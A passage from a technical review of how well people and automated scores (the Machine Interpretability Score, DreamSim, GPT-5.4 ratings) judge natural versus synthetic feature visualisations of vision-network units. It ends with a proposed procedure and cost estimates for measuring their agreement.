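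With six models, however, the 95% intervals run from about .09 to .98 and from .03 to .98. Part of the correlation comes from the two supervised models, which do well on everything. Among the other four, the correlations calculated from the published medians are about .75 and .61. The pointing scores also depend somewhat on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method, the new and old rankings of the six models had a Spearman correlation of .71.

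By contrast, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that established interpretability measures for vision sparse autoencoders did not correlate with one another or with an automated score that they had checked in a user study. Several of those measures describe mathematical properties of the autoencoder, such as how sparse its features are, so they may have less in common than two questions people answer about the same pictures.

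Even if the tasks' average scores correlated perfectly across models, the tasks could still disagree about individual features. Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people can locate but not describe, and of features that they can describe but not locate. The model averages would hide such cases if they were about equally common in every model.

Pointing scores may also depend on a different property from forced-choice scores. Across the six models, pointing scores had a correlation of .91 with how concentrated a feature's activation was in a small area. In the 2023 forced-choice data, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between a similar measure and the scores of individual units. A concentrated feature is easier to point at, but the first result compares models and the second compares units, so the difference may not be due to the tasks.

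### The missing condition

Participants in the 2026 study saw a MACO image together with photographs and their heatmaps, so the strong correlation between the tasks can't show whether the same features are clear in both kinds of picture.

Testing this requires two separate groups who click on the same new photographs, one group shown nine photographs as the explanation and the other shown nine synthetic images. A third group should click without any explanation, to measure how well people can guess. The main comparison should leave out the heatmaps, because they show people exactly where to look in each photograph and would give the photograph group an advantage that owes little to the photographs themselves. A fourth group could see the heatmaps, to measure how much the heatmaps help.

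Each feature would also need many more answers than in the 2026 study, which planned 1,677 pointing trials per model for between 545 and 1,305 features, or only one to three clicks per feature. Colin and colleagues chose this design after a pilot in which testing more units made a model's average more stable than testing each unit repeatedly did. The design is sensible for comparing models, but a ranking of features based on one or two clicks each would be mostly noise.

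The units from the 2023 study would be the best place to start, because their forced-choice scores already exist and the IMI dataset contains the pictures. The seven convolutional networks have 588 units with both kinds of explanation. With 30 clicks per unit in each of the three groups, the experiment would need 52,920 clicks. The 2026 study paid each participant $2.95 for about 36 responses. At that rate, the experiment would need roughly 1,500 participants and cost about $4,400, before fees and exclusions.

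Each unit would then have four scores, one for each combination of explanation and task. Correlations between these scores would help distinguish the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task.

| Scores compared | What a high correlation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same explanation, different tasks | The task matters little to which units seem clear |
| Different explanations, same task | The explanation matters little, or both groups share cues from the task |
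| Different explanations, different tasks | Some units are clearer than others however people are tested |

The forced-choice format would be an unlikely cause of the low correlations published in 2023 if scores from the same explanation agreed well across tasks but natural exemplars and synthetic images still disagreed within the pointing task. If the two agreed much better in the pointing task, even after allowing for what people can guess without pictures, the published correlations would reflect the format more than the units.

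In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a very small version of this design, using the same nine GoogLeNet units, all from 3 × 3 filters, in both the occlusion task and their repeat of the forced-choice task. Each unit received 130 forced-choice answers and 50 occlusion answers per method, so its scores are fairly precise. But with nine units, a rank correlation has to reach about .70 to be significant.

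Other tasks would be easy to adapt. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants see a cluster of 24 photographs from one end of a channel's ranking and choose which of two other clusters matches it. Replacing the first cluster with synthetic images would give a second score for the same channel, and using 24 photographs per option would reduce the influence of any single confusing query. But people could still answer by elimination. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students rated whether features were interpretable, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Such ratings are quick to collect for both natural and synthetic images, but like confidence ratings, they can't replace a test of accuracy.

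## Using automated scores to measure agreement at scale

The published correlations are based on 84 units per network. GoogLeNet has about seven thousand units, so its correlation of .37 comes from roughly 1% of them. If a program could do the forced-choice task in place of people, a researcher could score every unit under both explanation methods and pay only for computing time. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a program, which produces the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

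### A similarity model in place of a participant

The program receives the same pictures as a participant: two query photographs and two sets of nine reference images. It uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how alike two images look to a person, to compare them. Fu, Tamir and colleagues trained the model on human judgements of image pairs (*DreamSim*, 2023). It uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measures the similarity of two images as the cosine between their lists, from −1 to 1.

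Let q⁺ be the query image that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the other one. E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating references. For each trial, the program does the following:

1. It averages the similarities between a query image and the nine images in a reference set. This gives four numbers: s(q⁺, E⁺), s(q⁺, E⁻), s(q⁻, E⁺) and s(q⁻, E⁻).
2. For each query image, it calculates how much closer the image is to the strongly activating set: Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) and Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻).
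3. It subtracts Δ⁻ from Δ⁺. A positive result means that the program matched the queries correctly.
4. It turns the result into a probability of answering correctly, p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) and α = .16.

The unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different pictures.

In an invented trial for the feather unit, the query images are a parrot and a lorry, and the references are photographs. The parrot has an average similarity of .46 to the strongly activating photographs and .22 to the weakly activating ones, so Δ⁺ is .24. The lorry's average similarities are .20 and .26, so Δ⁻ is −.06. The difference between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ is .30, and the program answers correctly.

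The formula as printed then gives p = σ(.16 × .30) ≈ .51, barely above guessing. It could never give more than about .65, because the difference between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ can't exceed 4. The published scores reach .99, so the program probably divides by .16 instead of multiplying. That gives a more sensible σ(.30 ÷ .16) ≈ .87 for the parrot trial. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only α to the human data, using 5% of the units in the IMI dataset, so that the machine scores would cover about the same range as human scores.

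Because the MIS averages probabilities, a narrow success adds less to it than a clear one. Two units rarely get exactly the same score, so the many ties in the human data mostly disappear.

The program can also succeed by elimination, as people do. Rearranging the terms makes this visible:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket measures which query image looks more like the strongly activating references, and the second measures which looks more like the weakly activating ones. The two brackets count equally, but in the parrot trial they are .26 and .04, so most of the evidence comes from the strongly activating references, the birds. The second bracket alone could produce a high score for a unit with clear weakly activating images and confusing strongly activating ones.

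### How well the score matches people

Across all units in the IMI dataset, the MIS and the human score correlate at .80, close to the noise ceiling of .82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated. The correlation is higher when scores are averaged over the units in each of 14 combinations of model and test setting (rank correlation .94, Pearson correlation .98). All these figures are for natural exemplars.

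The averages turn out to be an undemanding test. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS:

| Similarity model | Rank correlation across model averages | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | .94 | .80 |
| DISTS | .96 | .70 |
| LPIPS | .95 | about .50 |

LPIPS orders the models as well as DreamSim does but is much worse at ordering units. Errors on single units cancel out when averaged over many units. Only the last column is relevant to agreement between explanation methods, and even that column pools units from different models.

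Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions for units that people had not yet seen. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The highest group had an average MIS of .99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged .63 in GoogLeNet and .59 in ResNet-50. They then tested 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who scored significantly better on the high-MIS units than on randomly chosen ones, and significantly worse on the low-MIS units. The human averages were also close to the predicted values.

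This is strong evidence that the MIS can find very clear and very unclear units. The correlation of .85 between machine and human scores is less informative, because the experiment compares two extreme groups. If the groups' human averages are 38 points apart and units within each group vary by 12 points, a program that could tell the groups apart but couldn't rank the units within them would still reach about .85.

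### What the 2024 study found for synthetic images

The MIS is calculated from reference images, which depend on the explanation method, so a unit has one MIS with photographs and another with synthetic images. This is why Zimmermann and colleagues stress that the score isn't a general property of the unit. They add that other methods may need different settings, and recommend averaging over several sets of explanations if the method involves chance, as gradient ascent from random noise does.

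Their main results nevertheless use only photographs, so the data cannot be used to measure agreement between natural exemplars and synthetic visualisations. These results cover more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that scoring this many units with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

In an appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the reference photographs with synthetic images and kept every other setting, including α, the same. They averaged the machine scores for each model and compared them with the human averages, finding a rank correlation of .88 and a Pearson correlation of .95. The machine averages ranged from roughly .55 to .70, and the human averages from roughly .55 to .75.

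The similar ranges are reassuring, since a similarity model that failed completely on synthetic images would have put every average near .50. But the human study has synthetic scores for only seven networks, so the 95% interval for the rank correlation of .88 runs from about .35 to .98. More importantly, the appendix reports no correlation across single units. For photographs, LPIPS correlated at .95 across model averages but only about .50 across units, so predictions for single units could be equally poor on synthetic images despite the .88.

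Anyone could fill this gap with the IMI dataset, but nobody appears to have published the result.

### False disagreement from the similarity model

A similarity model may handle synthetic images worse than people do. If so, some units would get a low synthetic MIS even though their images are clear to a person, and the machine scores for natural and synthetic images would agree less than the human scores do.

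DreamSim was trained on pairs of images from text-to-image models, which looked like ordinary pictures rather than the patterns that gradient ascent produces. *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, a thesis on DreamSim, reports that the model focuses heavily on foreground objects and the meaning of the scene, and is also sensitive to colour and layout. It also works well on real photographs. But a patch of plumage has no foreground object, so DreamSim may give it a low similarity score when comparing it with a parrot.

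Networks can also easily detect that an image is synthetic. Geirhos and colleagues trained a classifier to tell synthetic visualisations from photographs, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. GoogLeNet responded to the two kinds of image most differently in its early and middle layers. This difference is probably a greater risk for a similarity model that relies on such layers, such as LPIPS, which combines several layers, than for one that compares late representations.

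The artificial look of synthetic images doesn't necessarily distort the MIS. If it lowered every similarity between a photograph and a synthetic image by .20, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ would not change, because each is a difference between two such similarities.

Problems arise when the differences themselves shrink. Suppose the parrot now has a similarity of .21 to the synthetic plumage and .12 to the weakly activating patterns, and the lorry has .10 and .13. The difference of differences falls from .30 to .12, and p falls from .87 to .68, although a person who recognises feathers would find this trial easy. The ranking of units would stay the same if the differences shrank by the same proportion for every unit. It changes if they shrink more for some units than for others, such as more for textures than for dogs' heads.

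The size of the effect on agreement depends on how well the machine scores follow people's true scores under each method. If the machine's errors under the two methods are unrelated, then approximately

machine agreement = human agreement × accuracy with photographs × accuracy with synthetic images

where "accuracy" is the correlation between machine scores and noise-free human scores. With a human agreement of .50 and an accuracy of .95 for photographs, an accuracy of .90 for synthetic images gives a machine agreement of .43. An accuracy of .50 gives .24, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the two kinds of picture have little in common.

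Errors can also create false agreement when they affect both scores. If DreamSim is not sensitive enough to backgrounds, a unit that responds to gravel might get a low score with both photographs and synthetic images, even though people find both easy. Using the same query photographs for both scores would add to the false agreement.

Averaging over nine references also affects the scores, especially for polysemantic units. Suppose the references for the unit that responds to clocks and cauliflowers show seven clocks and two cauliflowers, and the query is a cauliflower. If its similarity is .60 to each cauliflower and .20 to each clock, the average is only .29, even though a person could notice the two cauliflowers. Averaging may therefore underrate photographs for the units where they have an advantage over synthetic images. Using the highest similarity instead gives .60, but then a single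 accidental resemblance can decide the trial.

### Similarity within a set of photographs

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, defines an earlier automated measure, an interpretability index, as the average pairwise similarity of the five photographs that activate a unit most. The idea is that a unit with one clear meaning should have top photographs that look alike. The index doesn't need query images.

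To check the underlying similarity model, Klindt and colleagues had a program take the forced-choice task. It used LPIPS to choose the query image with the highest similarity to any of the nine strongly activating references. They then compared its choices with people's choices for ResNet-50, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached up to .71 in early layers and was lower in later ones, so they limited most of their further analysis of networks to an early layer. They preferred the index to the program's accuracy because many accuracy scores were tied at the maximum and couldn't be ranked.

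Klindt and colleagues left out synthetic images on the grounds that people understand them less well, so the study contains no figure for agreement. One could calculate the same index for a unit's synthetic images, but it would be hard to interpret. The 2017 recipe is designed to make the images differ, so the index would partly measure how different the optimisation had made them. The index would also be high for a polysemantic unit if its synthetic images all showed the same meaning.

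### Ratings by a language model

Language models that accept images can judge pictures more flexibly than a similarity model. In a 2026 pilot, Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate synthetic images for 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from the vision model DINOv3. For each neuron or feature, they gave GPT-5.4 a grid of four images made with EnergyDPS and asked it to name the concept the images share and rate its clarity from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

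| | Average rating | Share rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

The features scored clearly higher than the neurons, which supports the view that single neurons often mix several meanings. But GPT-5.4 rated no natural exemplars, so the pilot can't show whether the neurons with poor synthetic images also have confusing photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two layers and calculated the MIS with natural exemplars. In a GoogLeNet layer where units already averaged .91, the features offered no strong benefit. In a ResNet-50 layer, the average rose from .854 to at most .922. The gain in the pilot ratings looks larger, but the networks, tests and scales all differ, so this is not evidence that features help more with synthetic images than with photographs.

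A high rating also doesn't show that the images predict how a unit responds to photographs, because four images can share an obvious concept that has little to do with those responses. And raters use the scale very differently. In the related study of 100 features, the four people's average ratings for MACO images ranged from 1.02 to 2.77. GPT-5.4 gave these images 2.09 and Google's Gemini-3-flash-lite gave them 2.57. GPT-5.4 rated DiffExplainer's images slightly higher than MACO's, while Gemini rated them much lower. Zhou and colleagues didn't report whether the language models and the people ranked the individual features similarly.

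A better use of a language model would be to give it the forced-choice task in two separate conversations, one with photographs and one with synthetic images, and score each by its correct answers. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest using such models to calculate the MIS, since they could also describe in words what a unit responds to. A language model might recognise a patch of plumage as feathers where DreamSim would not, but someone would also have to check its answers against human ones.

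### A procedure for a whole model

Nobody has yet calculated agreement across all the units in a network. The following procedure would do so for GoogLeNet or one of the other six networks that have human scores under both methods.

1. Run ImageNet's training set through the network and record every unit's activations. Leave out the first and last layers and any unit whose activation barely changes. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude units whose highest and lowest activations differ by less than 10⁻⁸.
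2. For each unit, use the 180 strongest photographs as references and the next 40 as query images. Assign the queries alternately to the natural and the synthetic test, so that they are equally extreme but never the same. Do the same at the weak end of the ranking.
3. Make nine strongly and nine weakly activating synthetic images per unit, and a second set from different random noise for at least some units.
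4. Calculate both scores from 20 trials each. Repeat this with fresh pictures for a sample of units to see how stable the scores are.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two scores, over all units and within each layer.

Scoring with photographs is fast because DreamSim has to process each one only once. Zimmermann and colleagues needed on average less than an hour on one graphics card to score a whole model. Synthetic images take much longer. At two minutes per batch, the fastest time in the 2023 study, and eleven batches in each direction, GoogLeNet's seven thousand units would take about seven months on one card. A random sample of 1,000 units would take about a month and would still be enough to estimate a correlation near .30 to within about .06.

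Step 4 is necessary because the published check of whether 20 trials are enough is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that GoogLeNet's scores approach their 20-trial values as the number of trials rises towards 20, but the scores would have to do this even if 20 trials were too few.

Two controls would show how much of the correlation comes from cues that have little to do with the explanations. The first is a machine version of the test by Colin and colleagues, with middle-ranked photographs in place of the strongly activating references. If these scores also correlate between the two conditions, elimination contributes to the agreement. The second is the same procedure run on an untrained network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 already scores above chance with photographs, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The agreement measured in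 an untrained network would therefore show how much simple colour cues can contribute.

The machine scores then need to be compared with human scores, separately for each explanation method and within the same network. On the 84 units that people have already judged, the synthetic MIS should predict human synthetic scores about as well as the noise in those scores allows. If, after allowing for noise, it predicts them much less accurately than the natural MIS predicts human natural scores, the automated estimate of agreement is probably too low.

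A new experiment could test the disagreements by showing people natural and synthetic images for 42 units with a high natural and a low synthetic MIS, and for 42 with the reverse pattern. With 30 answers per unit and method, this would take 5,040 answers and cost about $630 at the rate estimated for GoogLeNet. If people do well with the synthetic images for units with a low synthetic MIS, the disagreement came from the similarity model.

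These deliberately chosen units can't be used to correct the overall estimate, which requires a random sample:

corrected agreement = machine agreement over all units + (human agreement in the sample − machine agreement in the sample)

The human agreement should first be corrected for noise. If the machine scores then correlate at .20 over all units and .22 in the sample, and the human scores correlate at .50 in the sample, the corrected value is .20 + (.50 − .22) = .48. The existing 84 units over-represent small layers in most of the networks, so the machine agreement over all units needs the same weighting by layer. With only 84 units, the difference in brackets is also very uncertain unless machine and human scores match closely. Several hundred human-tested units would make the correction much more useful, but reusing them for a later method of making synthetic images would require people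 to judge the new images too.
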